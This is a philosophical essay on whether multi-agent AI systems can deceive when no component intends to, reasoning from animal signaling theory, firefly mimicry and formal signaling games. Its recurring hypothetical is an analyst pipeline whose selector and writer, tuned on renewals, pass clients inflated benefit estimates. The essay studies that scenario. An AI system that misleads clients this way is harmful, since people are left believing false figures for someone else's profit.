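# Deception Without a Deceiving Agent in Optimized Multi-Agent AI Systems

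## The question, and the ideas it rests on

In ordinary speech, a person who deceives wants someone else to believe something false. Biologists also use the word for animal behavior that requires no such intention. The examples in *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte 2017) include harmless snakes that behave like venomous ones, monkeys that give a predator alarm when no predator is near and then get at the food, and crabs that frighten rivals with a regrown claw much weaker than it looks. Philosophers who study signaling have tried to explain what, other than intention, makes such behavior deceptive. Their answers also bear on software that joins several AI models into one system, which its operators adjust according to how people respond to the output. Such a system might regularly mislead its readers, to somebody's profit, though no model inside it intends to mislead anyone. The question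 is whether that would be deception or a series of errors that happen to be profitable.

### A firefly that answers for another species

The standard example is a firefly. Males of the genus *Photinus* fly after dusk, flashing a pattern specific to their species, and a female in the grass replies with a flash after a characteristic delay. The male then comes down to mate. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, also reply to these males and eat the ones they can catch.

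Naturalists had suspected this for years. When people kept several kinds of firefly in one jar overnight, they tended to find a single *Photuris* female in the morning, along with the remains of the others. But nobody had watched it happen in the field until Lloyd (1965), who described five encounters in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris*. He was searching for *Photinus* females, which are hard to find, by imitating the males' flashes with a flashlight, and *Photuris* females answered him. At one site the reply came after 5.5 seconds, the delay of the local *Photinus* females. At another, where a different *Photinus* species lived, it came after 2.2 seconds, which matched that species. In Gainesville, Florida, he watched one female for half an hour while she answered twelve passing males, dimming her flash as they came closer. The last male landed about 7 centimeters from her. A few flashes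 later Lloyd turned on his light and saw that she had caught the male and was chewing on him.

A deceptive signal can be worth sending even if it fails with most of those who see it. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) reports 92 observations of hunting females in a forest in central Mexico, nine of which ended in a capture. The males often hovered within a meter for several minutes, trading flashes without coming nearer. A female that catches a male gets a meal and defensive steroids that she cannot make herself.

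The copying may also be less exact than the story suggests. Maquitico, Vergara and colleagues (2022), in *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi*, point out that if males of the prey species approach almost any answering glow, a hunting female could lure them with the same reply she gives her own mates. They had not yet measured whether the females they studied do this. A female who did would be misleading males with a signal that evolved for honest courtship, and it is less obvious that this counts as deception.

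### What intention does in the traditional definition

The sender is whatever produces a signal, and the receiver is whoever responds to it. By the dictionary definition, a sender deceives by causing someone to believe something false. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) explains why many philosophers find this too broad. A white object that looks red in a certain light would count as a deceiver. Steffi would also count if she told Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expected a talk on C. S. Lewis. She would count even if she had the day wrong and passed on her mistake. Some philosophers accept this and say that people can deceive inadvertently. Many others say that such people only mislead, and use "deceive" only for what people do on purpose.

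Traditionally, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Philosophers have amended this definition in several ways, all of which keep the word "intentionally". In one version by Thomas Carson, the deceiver need only lack the belief that the claim is true. This covers Bas van Fraassen's case in which Michael convinces Gertrude that a bridge is safe though he has no idea whether it is, and the bridge is dangerous. Another of Carson's versions also counts keeping a false belief alive. Mahon's own version requires the deceiver to work by producing evidence, so drugging a man into believing in vampires does not count.

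The definition doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all. Someone can deceive by packing a bag as though for a holiday, and an academic can deceive by truthfully booking a restaurant table as "Dr." so that the staff will assume they are a rich physician. This will matter for AI systems because a report can mislead through someone's choice of what to include, even if whoever produced each figure did so sincerely.

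The firefly does not come close to qualifying, because she would have to intend that the male believe something and have some view of whether it is true. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object that a definition is too narrow if it excludes species like the firefly, which have evolved to mislead. Their second objection concerns the receiver. A big bet at the poker table may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, but it may still raise enough doubt to make him fold. Being misled can be a matter of degree, a shift of confidence away from the truth. In this sense, an output counts as misleading when it leaves its receiver with a less accurate belief, whatever the cause.

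### The error condition

Removing "intentionally" would let the definition cover the firefly, but it would also make Steffi a deceiver again, along with everyone who ever passed on a wrong train time in good faith. Artiga and Paternotte call the requirement that a definition separate deception from honest mistakes the "error condition", and they hold that no acceptable account can give it up. This creates a dilemma, because a definition that requires intention excludes the firefly, while one that doesn't violates the error condition.

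Most people who write about human deception require intention and leave biologists to define the word separately. Artiga and Paternotte think this is a mistake. Their strongest reason is the practical difficulty of finding out whether some animals, especially primates, mislead intentionally. A theory that sharply separates intentional from unintentional deception cannot classify a misleading act until someone has established whether it was intentional. Language models raise the same difficulty. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic Deception*, notes that philosophers still dispute whether such models have beliefs and intentions, and that definitions of AI deception therefore often refer only to behavior, though he thinks such definitions miss the more sophisticated forms.

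Fallis and Lewis give a good explanation of why intention worked in definitions of deception. If someone sends a misleading signal in order to mislead, it is no accident that the receiver is misled. Anything else that explains why the misleading keeps happening could replace intention in the definition. The two main candidates in the literature are that the sender gains by misleading and that selection kept the trait because it misleads. Misleading that is no accident for either of these reasons is functional deception, whether or not anyone intends it.

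Misleading people regularly is not enough for deception. A shop scale that always reads a little heavy misleads every customer in the same direction, but it is still only a bad scale. Now suppose the shopkeeper owns a dozen scales, never tests them against a standard weight, and each month throws out whichever one earned the least. After a year or so, a heavy-reading scale will probably be on the counter, and it will be there because it reads heavy. The shopkeeper may not know this. Whether his customers are being deceived, and if so by whom, is roughly the question that AI systems raise, though the parts of an AI system are much more capable than a scale.

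*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction for AI. It distinguishes a chatbot's confabulations, which are simply inaccurate, from a regular pattern of false beliefs in users that arises because the system is optimizing for something other than truth, such as winning a game or pleasing the user. Its definition of deception does not require the system to have beliefs or goals. The paper covers the behavior of whole systems and does not examine what their separate parts do.

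### Systems with several parts, and how people tune them

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Engineers call the model an agent when it has a task and some means of carrying it out, such as files to search, a calculator, or a way to pass on results. A composite system combines several models or agents, usually with simpler parts such as a filter that blocks certain answers or a rule that picks one of several candidates. Each model, agent, or simpler part is a component. The receiver, the person who gets the system's output, typically sees one product and not its parts, just as a newspaper reader doesn't see a story's drafts or the editor's cuts.

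Optimization is any process that keeps or strengthens what scores well. Reinforcement learning adjusts the numbers inside a model so that answers that earned a high score become more likely. Another method, which takes less computation, leaves the model unchanged, has it write several answers, and releases the one with the best score. Prompt search tries many wordings of the instructions and keeps the one that works. Market testing shows different versions to different customers and drops the versions that sell less. Natural selection acts on fireflies in a comparable way, although no engineer chooses the score.

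All of these can run without anyone, or anything, knowing why an output scored well. Where the score comes from people's reactions, such as ratings or purchases, accuracy affects it only as far as people can detect accuracy and care about it. Often they do both. For example, a navigation app that gives wrong directions will lose its users. The problem is confined to the many matters on which receivers cannot easily check what they read.

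Optimization can also act on different parts of a system. An engineer can train one component and leave the others unchanged, or adjust only how the components fit together. In the second case the models don't change, so inspecting any one of them would reveal no difference.

### The analyst pipeline

Suppose a company sells a product by subscription and, before each renewal date, sends the client an automated report on how much the product has benefited the client's business. Ten analyst agents separately estimate the benefit from the same records. Their estimates differ because the records are patchy and each agent has to make choices, such as which months to compare or how to handle a missing quarter. Each analyst reports what it found, and a selector then forwards one of the ten estimates and discards the rest. A writer agent turns that estimate into a readable report, which the client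 reads before deciding whether to renew.

The company tunes the pipeline on renewals. It tries different rules for the selector and different instructions for the writer, and keeps the versions that are followed by more renewals. In the simplest case, the analysts don't change. Nobody has told any part of the system to be optimistic, and the tuning process never compares a report with the benefit the client actually got. The client does not know that nine other estimates existed.

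### Three things "no deceiver" can mean

Suppose the tuned reports do come to mislead clients. Someone who says that nobody in the system is deceiving them could be making any of these claims:

- No component intends to mislead. Neither the analysts, nor the selector, nor the writer aims at the client's having a false belief.
- No component represents the deception. No part carries and uses an internal state that stands for the claim's falsity, or for the client's being misled.
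- The whole system does not intend it either. The pipeline, taken as a single thing, has no intention to mislead the client.

The claim about the components' intentions is the easiest to satisfy. The selector may be a few lines of code, the analysts each give their honest best estimate, and the writer works from the figure it receives. But the case of the bridge raises a complication. If the writer's instructions have drifted toward making the client confident, and if the writer can have aims at all, then it may be aiming to convince the client of a figure on which it has no view. By Carson's looser definition, that is enough for deception when the figure is false, so the claim also requires that no component have this aim. Denying that language models have intentions of any kind would make the claim true, but it would then be equally true of a single model that writes out a plan to lie and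 follows it, and we would learn nothing specific to composite systems.

Whether any component represents the deception needs a separate argument. A writer agent that doesn't aim to mislead anyone might still internally represent that the figure looks too high, and might avoid awkward details because of it. Reading the agent's instructions can't rule this out. That takes evidence about the model's internal states, and Park and colleagues cite early attempts to get it by predicting from those states whether the model represents a sentence as true. The selector raises a stranger difficulty. If it has come to favor estimates that skip the missing quarter, and these happen to run high, it is unclear whether that preference represents falsity or only correlates with it.

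The claim about the whole pipeline is even harder to assess. People say that a company intends things no single employee intends, and if that is ever literally true, it might be true of the pipeline. The tuned system responds to what keeps clients paying, and if clients' tastes changed, further tuning would change the reports to match. Deciding whether this responsiveness amounts to an intention requires a theory of intention, because examining the components one at a time cannot settle the question.

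None of the three claims covers the people who run the system. An employee who notices that the reports run high, and lets the tuning continue because renewals are up, is knowingly leaving clients with a false belief. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan call that deception by omission. She would be a familiar sort of deceiver, and the puzzle would mostly go away. The example therefore assumes that nobody at the company has noticed.

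## Deception defined by who gains: signaling games

A definition of deception that doesn't mention intention can still separate deception from honest error by whether the sender benefits. The firefly gets a meal and the company that runs the pipeline keeps a subscriber, but Steffi, who had the wrong day for the talk, gains nothing. Philosophers make this idea exact with a small mathematical model that David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969).

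### The game

The world is in one of several states, each with a known prior probability. The sender observes the state and sends one of several signals. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each combination of state and act determines a payoff for the sender and a payoff for the receiver. In the simplest version, sending a signal does not reduce the sender's payoff.

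A sender's strategy gives the probability of sending each signal in each state. A receiver's strategy gives the probability of taking each act after each signal. The two strategies are in equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Signals have no meaning at the start. If senders use one signal only when it is raining, receivers can come to treat it as a sign of rain, but any other signal would have worked as well.

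David Lewis studied games in which both players want the same outcome. Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), added games in which their interests conflict, and applied the model to creatures as simple as bacteria. The payoffs need not be anything that anyone enjoys. Fallis and Lewis use urns to explain the usual assumption about evolution. Each state has an urn of colored balls, with one color per signal, and the sender chooses a signal by drawing a ball from the current state's urn. If that signal's payoff is above the average for that state, more balls of its color go into the urn, and if it is below, some come out. Signals with higher payoffs become common even though nobody in this process wants anything.

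### From animal signals to probabilities

In *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005), the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki call a signal deceptive when the receiver registers it and responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is false. A *Photinus* male who sees the predator's flash comes down, which would be sensible if the flash meant a female of his species was there, but there is no such female. Searcy and Nowicki do not require the receiver to lose anything. Neither does *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, which defines deception as sending misleading or distorted information to the deceiver's benefit.

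These conditions rely on what a signal means, and it is not easy to say what a flash means to a beetle. Skyrms avoids the question by talking only about probabilities. The information that a signal *m* carries about a state *q* is

I(m, q) = log₂ [ P(q | m) / P(q) ]

where P(q) is the prior probability of the state and P(q | m) is its probability given the signal. The unit is the bit. A signal that doubles a state's probability carries one bit in its favor, and a signal that halves it carries minus one.

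Skyrms says a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state. He defines deception as misinformation that the sender sends systematically and that "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver". To decide who benefits and who loses, he compares each player's payoff with what that player would have received if the receiver had known the state for certain.

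Skyrms did not think the receiver's loss mattered much, and Fallis and Lewis drop it from the definition. Requiring a loss would rule out white lies, which people tell for the other person's good. The sender's gain also explains why a misleading signal persists, while the receiver's loss does not.

### The firefly in numbers

Suppose a *Photinus* male is flashing over a patch of grass. With probability 0.2 the patch holds a female of his own species, with probability 0.05 it holds a *Photuris* predator, and otherwise it is empty. Mates and predators always answer with the same flash, so he gets an answer with probability 0.25. Given an answer, the probability of a mate is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, and the probability of a predator is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

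| State | Prior | After an answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | 0.20 | 0.80 | +2 bits |
| Predator | 0.05 | 0.20 | +2 bits |
| Nobody | 0.75 | 0 | ruled out |

Now suppose a predator answered. The false state "mate" has gained 2 bits, so the flash carries misinformation by Skyrms's definition. The flash is also deception, because the predator benefits by eating the male. But the true state "predator" has gained 2 bits as well. Mates are still four times as likely as predators, as they were before the flash, so the male has learned only that someone is there, which is true.

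This calculation assumes that the male accounts for predators at the right rate. When the mimicry first appeared, males presumably responded as though only mates sent the flash. A predator's flash would then have lowered their estimated probability of a predator from 0.05 to 0.

### Whether the male is misled

Fallis and Lewis think that Skyrms's definition of misinformation is too broad. In their counterexample, a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so your probabilities go from one third each to one half, one half, and zero. One of the two remaining cups is empty, and you now think it more likely to hide the ball, so Skyrms's definition counts what you saw as misinformation. The definition also gives odd results when beliefs change twice. Suppose that the first of three states is the true one and that a receiver begins with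 one third on each. A signal that moves the receiver to 2/5 on the first, 2/5 on the second and 1/5 on the third carries misinformation, and so does a later signal that returns the receiver to one third on each.

They propose instead that a signal misleads when it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Several rules can score accuracy. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability given to the true state. The Brier rule adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the truth (1 for the true state, 0 for the others), so a lower score is better.

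On both rules, the male who allows for predators becomes more accurate. His probability for the true state rises from 0.05 to 0.2, and his Brier score falls from 1.505 to 1.28. Fallis and Lewis accept the implication that the predator's flash was deceptive when the mimicry began but is only sneaky once males have adapted, though they agree it still seems deceptive.

This conclusion depends on how rare predators are and how one divides up the states. If predators are ten times rarer, with a probability of 0.005, the flash raises the male's Brier score from 1.66 to 1.90, because it moves so much probability to "mate". Fallis and Lewis have argued elsewhere that cases of this kind show the Brier rule to be a bad measure. The division of states matters because the male has to decide whether to land. If "predator" and "nobody" become a single state, "no mate", the flash lowers the probability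 of the true state from 0.8 to 0.2. With only two states, every measure of accuracy counts that as misleading. Merging the states ignores a difference that matters greatly to the male, so it can't be the whole description either, but it does isolate the belief that leads him to land.

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* (Zack Davis, 2020) works through the firefly example with different numbers and finds the same pattern. A reader replied with a case that shows the distinction more clearly. A seeker is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two thirds of the witnesses want to help and one third want to hinder, and everyone knows this. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but his probability for south rises to 2/3, so he walks in exactly the wrong direction. By a measure that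 considers only the probability of the truth, the witness would count as having informed him.

### Gains that keep a signal going

Fallis and Lewis also object to how Skyrms measures the sender's benefit. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, where full disclosure would have earned 0, so the sender benefits by Skyrms's comparison. But a signal that conveys nothing would have earned 12. The sender's average payoff in that state is 4.5, so the misleading signal would become rarer in the urn model. The sender may be using it only by mistake, so Skyrms's definition fails the error condition. To meet that condition, a definition must require a gain that would keep the signal in use.

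Their examples build on one of Skyrms's games, to which they add a story about an imaginary species with three types of female. Each female signals her type, and the male then chooses where to mate. In the table, her payoff comes first and his second.

| Type of female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Purely Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

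Terrestrial and Amphibious females both prefer the beach, where the male does a little worse than he could. Suppose each of these types sends her own signal seven times out of nine and the other type's signal the rest of the time. After either signal, going to the beach gives a male a sure payoff of 8, while acting on the signal gives him 7.8 on average, so he goes to the beach. This arrangement is an equilibrium. Fallis and Lewis call it deception when an Amphibious female sends the Terrestrial signal. The male's probability for her actual type then falls from 1/3 to 2/9, his probability for the wrong type rises to 7/9, and she gets 10, her highest possible payoff.

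This is not Fallis and Lewis's best example, because females of both types would also get a payoff of 10 if they all sent the same signal, which would mislead nobody. Fallis and Lewis reply that many equilibria of the game involve misleading signals. That shows misleading signals can easily persist in this game, but not that any female gains by misleading.

They have a better case in a variant with different payoffs, where the females so far have only two signals. Terrestrial females send one and the other females send the second. An Amphibious female gets 2 for sending her usual signal and 5 for pretending to be Terrestrial, so the pretense spreads. By the time two in seven Amphibious females do it, the signal misleads the male as in the previous game, and the sender's gain explains why. The pretense keeps spreading until every Amphibious female uses the Terrestrial signal. The signal then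 indicates only that she is Terrestrial or Amphibious, and a male who has kept up with the change gives each type a probability of one half. So selection can produce a deceptive signal and then end the deception by spreading the pretense to every Amphibious female.

### Two rival tests

In a 2011 review of Skyrms's book, Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguished uses of a signal by what would happen if they became more common. Some uses help sustain the signaling. Deceptive uses, if they became common enough, would make receivers stop responding. This fits the firefly quite well, because if most answers came from predators, males would do better to ignore them all.

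Fallis and Lewis reply that Godfrey-Smith's test often identifies deception correctly, but not always. In the mating game, males would still go to the beach even if every Amphibious female sent the Terrestrial signal, so by this test her misleading signal is not deceptive. The test also wrongly classes her honest signal as deceptive, because if Amphibious females sent it more than eight times in nine, males would take them to the water instead. The objection about the honest signal is more serious, because it doesn't depend on the questionable claim that the females' pretense was deception.

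McWhirter, in *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, defines deception relative to a population of senders. As Fallis and Lewis describe his account, receivers cannot tell how a particular sender behaves, so they respond in the way that suits the average sender. A sender deceives them if it profits by departing from the average use of the signal. For example, 80 percent of the animals that answer a *Photinus* male are mates, so a predator that answers him departs from the average use. McWhirter also applies the definition to chicks that beg for food and mantis shrimps that bluff.

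Fallis and Lewis object that a whole population could mislead in the same way, so that nobody departs from the average. A sender could also depart from it and leave receivers better informed. Still, McWhirter describes a common situation. A client who has read many companies' reports may know roughly how far to trust such reports in general and still be badly wrong about the one from the analyst pipeline.

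### Bringing meaning back

Under Fallis and Lewis's earlier definition, the adapted male firefly isn't misled, because he learns something true from the signal, that he is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. They later rejected this conclusion. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), they give signals propositional content, which can be true or false, and use it to explain how mimicry misleads the receiver.

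Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett show one way a game can supply such content. As Davis describes it, they take a signal's content from the part of the game in which sender and receiver have a common interest. *Photinus* males and females both gain by meeting, and between them the flash correlates with the presence of a mate. A predator that sends the same flash therefore sends a signal with false content, even if males know the odds that a flash comes from a predator. In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) reject any condition on payoffs in a definition of deception, but they agree that the content must not be "mate or predator", because a flash with that content could never be false.

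This takes the theory back to something like the meaning Searcy and Nowicki assumed. The gain from a misleading signal can explain why the signal persists, but the gain alone can't explain why the adapted firefly counts as misled. Reports written in English are easier to deal with because a stated benefit of 12 percent means 12 percent by convention, so it can be false regardless of what anyone has learned about the company that sent it.

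### Why receivers stay misled

A receiver who knows the sender's policy, meaning how often each signal goes out in each state, is hard to fool for long. Suppose he also has the right prior probabilities and updates by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence. Then the average of his later probabilities, weighted by how often he gets each signal, equals his prior:

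Σₘ P(m) · P(q | m) = P(q)

No signaling policy that the male firefly understands can push his belief in one direction overall. A quarter of the time he gets an answer, and his probability for "mate" rises to 0.8. The rest of the time he gets none, and it falls to 0. The average is 0.2, where he started. His accuracy, measured by the logarithmic rule, can't fall on average either. Particular signals may still leave him worse informed, but others make up for it. Likewise, a client who understood exactly how the pipeline chose its figure would discount it by the right amount.

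For deception to last, something has to weaken this protection, and one possibility is that lies are rare. Another reader of Davis's essay imagines a population in which 49 percent are good and truthful, 49 percent are evil and truthful, and 2 percent are evil liars. Suppose you know these percentages, and a stranger says yes when you ask whether he is good. You are right to raise your probability that he is good from 49 to 96 percent. If he is one of the liars, his lie has worked. Your beliefs are correct on average only because nearly everyone else tells the truth.

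When mimics are rare, the receiver also has good reason to keep responding. In the firefly example, landing benefits the male on average as long as the harm of death is less than four times the benefit of a mating. According to Artiga and Paternotte, mimics of this kind typically do worse as they become more common, because the signal they copy loses its effect.

A receiver may also adapt slowly. The *Photinus* males in Mexico that hovered for minutes without landing seem to have adapted partway. Adaptation requires some feedback about the true state and a sender whose policy stays the same. Neither is likely in the analyst pipeline, because the client never finds out the true benefit and the company may change the selector before each renewal.

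Or the receiver may be wrong about the policy. The client takes the figure for an ordinary estimate because he doesn't know that a selector picked it from ten. Each report then moves his belief too far, and no other report corrects the error.

### Deception in equilibrium

The economist Joel Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, holds that deception is possible even in equilibrium, where receivers interpret messages correctly given the sender's strategy. Roughly, he counts a message as deceptive if it leaves the receiver further from the truth than some other available message would have. This is consistent with the argument about averages because Sobel compares the receiver's beliefs with those the other message would have produced, not with those held before the message.

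In one of his examples there are two states, 0 and 1, and two messages, A and B. The sender always sends B in state 1 and chooses between A and B at random in state 0. Suppose the states are equally likely and the random choice is even. A receiver who gets B gives state 0 a probability of 1/3, while A would have made him certain of it, so sending B in state 0 is deceptive. This happens a quarter of the time, and it also lowers the receiver's probability for the true state from the 1/2 he started with. Averaged over all the messages he gets, his probability for state 0 is still 1/2.

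Under Sobel's definition, whether the firefly's flash is deceptive depends on what else the predator could have done. If her only alternative is to stay dark, the flash is not deceptive, because darkness would lead the male to conclude that nobody is there and leave him with no suspicion of a predator. If she could have given a signal that *Photinus* males recognize as a predator's, the flash is deceptive. Sobel also separates deception from lying, which for him depends only on the accepted meaning of the words. A seller who exaggerates, or a professor whose letters of recommendation are all glowing, is lying, but if the audience expects this and discounts it correctly, nobody is deceived.

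The choice of comparison also explains a dispute about Kant, who thought that universal lying would defeat itself. Skyrms replied with a modified mating game in which every signal at equilibrium is deceptive by his definition. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, answers that these signals don't mislead the receiver but only inform her less well than they could have. He grants that Skyrms is right about a broader sense of "deception", which he finds in Chisholm and Feehan. Sobel's definition is close to that broader sense, since it counts partial disclosure as deceptive when full disclosure was possible. But if misleading people means leaving them with less accurate beliefs than they had, then Fallis is right, and the signalers in Skyrms's game are only withholding information.

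### Deception in a fair arrangement

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez objects that these accounts find deception in arrangements that treat both sides fairly. He thinks of sender and receiver as jointly building a channel that turns states into acts. Each has a measure of how badly the channel serves them, which engineers call distortion. It is 0 when the payoff is the highest in the game and 1 when it is the lowest.

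In Skyrms's mating game, the best arrangement for the females gives them an average distortion of 0 and the males 0.133. The best arrangement for the males gives them 0 and the females 0.533. A range of compromises lies between the two, and none can be improved for one side without hurting the other. At the midpoint, the average payoff is 7.3 for a female and 9.3 for a male.

Martínez shows how signals could produce the midpoint. Terrestrial females send a "beach" signal 70 percent of the time and a "dry land" signal otherwise. Amphibious females send "beach" 30 percent of the time and "water" otherwise. Purely Aquatic females always send "water". Males follow the signal. When an Amphibious female sends "beach", the male's probability for her true type falls from 1/3 to 0.3, and her payoff is 10, instead of the 2 she would get under full disclosure. By Skyrms's definition, she has deceived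 him. The signal is also misleading by the stricter measures of accuracy that Fallis and Lewis favor, yet a committee of males and females could have designed the scheme.

The scheme would need somebody to enforce it because, as Martínez himself points out, none of these compromises is an equilibrium. A Terrestrial female gets 2 for sending "dry land" and 10 for sending "beach", so selection would soon eliminate her honest signal. The Amphibious female also gets 10 for her misleading signal, so it would become more common.

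But this reply doesn't answer Martínez's point that the same channel could work another way, with every female revealing her true type and the males choosing the beach at the agreed rates. Each side would then get exactly the same payoffs, and nobody would be misled. So the overall payoffs can't show whether anyone is deceived. They also can't show that a deceived party is exploited, which is the claim Martínez mainly disputes. He accepts that misleading plus benefit captures an important part of what people mean by deception, but he thinks "manipulation" is the wrong word for it here.

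Davis takes up the objection in *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* (2021), with the example of a public health agency that faces a shortage of face masks and advises people not to buy them, so that doctors can have them. Perhaps most people would accept this outcome, but they would still have a less accurate idea of what masks do. Davis therefore wants to keep distinguishing signals optimized to reflect the facts that matter to a decision from signals optimized to control the decision. Similarly, a client may be better off with the subscription and still think that it earns him twice what it does.

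## Deception defined by function: misleading as the selected effect

If we can't tell from payoffs whether a signal deceives, we may be able to tell from its history. Several philosophers hold that something is deceptive when it exists because it misleads, regardless of who benefits. They need a sense of "because" that explains the firefly's flash without assuming the firefly has a plan. Philosophers of biology had already developed one to explain why organs exist.

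### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but pumping is what the heart is for. The usual explanation is that animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which is why hearts exist today, and the noise merely came with the pumping. A trait's selected-effect function is the past effect that explains why it spread or survived. An effect that doesn't explain this, like the noise, is a by-product. A heart that barely pumps still has the function of pumping, so a trait can fail to perform its function.

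In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte extend the idea to artifacts, where a designer's intention takes the place of natural selection. A screwdriver's function is to drive screws because someone made it for that, even if nobody ever uses it. Artiga and Paternotte need both sources of function because they want one definition that covers both fireflies and human liars.

The older version of the theory covers only traits that helped their bearers reproduce. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) instead defines a trait's function as the activity that helped its bearer either reproduce more than others in its population or outlast them. Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, can therefore have functions. They have no offspring, but some persist while others wither, depending on what they do. If a synapse persists because it helps someone read, helping that person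 read can be its function.

Garson's theory requires a population whose members compete, so it doesn't give functions to pebbles on a beach. Hard pebbles outlast soft ones, but they don't compete for places there. The shopkeeper's scales do compete, because each month he throws out the one that earned him the least. On Garson's theory, a scale that survives because it reads heavy can therefore come to have reading heavy as its function. On the older theory, developed by Ruth Millikan, the scales can't acquire a new function by surviving, because nobody copies them. Philosophers who follow Millikan dispute that survival without copying is enough to give something a function.

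### A function of misinforming

Artiga and Paternotte set two conditions for a deceptive state. It must have the function of causing a misinformative state in someone (or of keeping someone from acquiring some information), and it must actually cause one. They use "state" broadly, to cover a flash, a claw, a pattern on a leaf or a spoken sentence. They include the second condition because "deceive" implies success, so a predator whose flash fools nobody has only tried to deceive.

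The definition meets the error condition because it excludes signals that mislead but don't have misleading as their function. A capuchin monkey that wrongly thinks it has seen a predator and calls the alarm misinforms its group. But capuchins have alarm calls because these often enough warned of real predators, so misinforming is not the call's function. The monkey didn't intend to mislead either, so its call is an error. The same holds for Steffi, who had the wrong day for the talk.

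Subordinate capuchins also use the alarm to get dominant ones away from food. Since the call sounds the same with or without a predator, the function must belong to the habit of calling when there is food to gain and no predator about. Likewise, when a *Photuris* female lures prey with her ordinary courtship reply, whether she deceives depends on whether the meals help to explain why such females answer males of other species.

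Since the definition doesn't mention signals, it covers cases that signaling games handle badly. Some passionflowers have spots that look like butterfly eggs, and butterflies whose larvae eat the plant tend to avoid them. The spots could be called a signal only in a sense so broad that almost anything would count. A cichlid fish in Lake Malawi plays dead and attacks the scavengers that come to feed on it.

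### Deception that costs the deceiver

Artiga and Paternotte's definition of deception requires neither a gain for the deceiver nor a loss for the deceived. A bird that overlooks one twig-like insect loses nothing if there is plenty of other prey. The primatologist Frans de Waal described a chimpanzee, Yeroen, who had hurt his hand in a fight and limped only when his rival was around. This looks like deception, although nobody knows whether the rival would have gained by attacking him again.

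Human lies show that the deceiver need not gain either. Erat and Gneezy, in an experimental study of white lies, classify lies by who gains. Artiga and Paternotte adopt this classification and name its four kinds with terms biologists use for social behavior.

| | The deceived party gains | The deceived party loses |
|---|---|---|
| The deceiver gains | Mutualistic: a polite lie that suits everyone | Selfish: the firefly's flash |
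| The deceiver loses | Altruistic: a dying man behaves badly so that his family will miss him less | Spiteful: someone risks his own reputation to spread a false rumor |

Erat and Gneezy found that some people will tell a lie that costs them a little and helps someone else a lot. The rumor is a weaker example, since it mostly hurts the person it is about rather than the people who believe it.

Artiga and Paternotte found no animal examples of mutualistic, altruistic or spiteful deception, so they invented some. In one, an ant marks its own queen with the scent of an intruder, and the other workers kill her. In another, some members of a species become able to detect an elusive predator and warn the group with the existing alarm call for a different predator. The group's escape isn't ideal but is better than staying, and the caller attracts the predator's attention. Artiga and Paternotte call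 this altruistic deception, but mention the objection that the call may now simply mean that one of the two predators is near, in which case it is true.

Artiga and Paternotte's main argument, which doesn't depend on these stories, is that a gain explains why a trait spread, and the explanation of deception need not be part of its definition. But selection can favor a trait for misleading only if its carriers, including the sender's relatives, did better overall because of it. So where nobody intends anything, the functional definition is closer to Fallis and Lewis's than it seems. Fallis and Lewis require a gain that would keep the signal in use, while Artiga and Paternotte require that misleading helped keep it in use.

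### What counts as misinformed

The definition doesn't say what "misinformative" means. According to Artiga and Paternotte, the philosopher Jonathan Birch, as well as Fallis and Lewis, objected that neither of the two obvious readings works. If a misinformed animal is one with a false belief, nothing can deceive an insect, assuming insects have no beliefs. If an animal is misinformed whenever something raises its probability for a state that isn't actual, as Skyrms has it, far too much counts as deception. For example, monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad. A bird that sees a monarch also raises its probability for a viceroy, but nobody thinks the monarch has deceived it.

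Artiga and Paternotte accept this objection in *Deception as Mimicry* and revise the definition. On their account, a mimic has a trait whose function is to cause in the receiver the same internal state that some model would cause, and the trait does this by partly copying the model. Mimicry is deceptive when that state has false content. The *Photuris* flash partly copies the flash of a *Photinus* female and puts the male in the state she would have caused, but here the state's content is false. The viceroy is a mimic but not a deceiver, because the similarity only keeps the bird from knowing which of two bad-tasting butterflies it has found.

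The revised definition requires insects to have states that can be true or false. Artiga and Paternotte use "representation" loosely enough to allow this, and they suggest that function can determine what a state represents. On a simple version, a state represents a mate if the mechanism that produces it has the function of producing it when a mate is there. Male fireflies that came down to flashes left offspring because mates were there. Predators contributed nothing to that success, so the state means "mate" and is false when a predator causes it. This account of content relies on the same historical theory of function.

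The revision also removes the clause about keeping someone from acquiring information, so hiding the truth is no longer enough for deception. Whether camouflage deceives then depends on whether the predator is in a state that amounts to "no prey here" or simply has no view on the matter. In the analyst pipeline, the client would not be deceived just because he didn't know about the nine discarded estimates, but he could be if he falsely believed that the product had earned him 12 percent.

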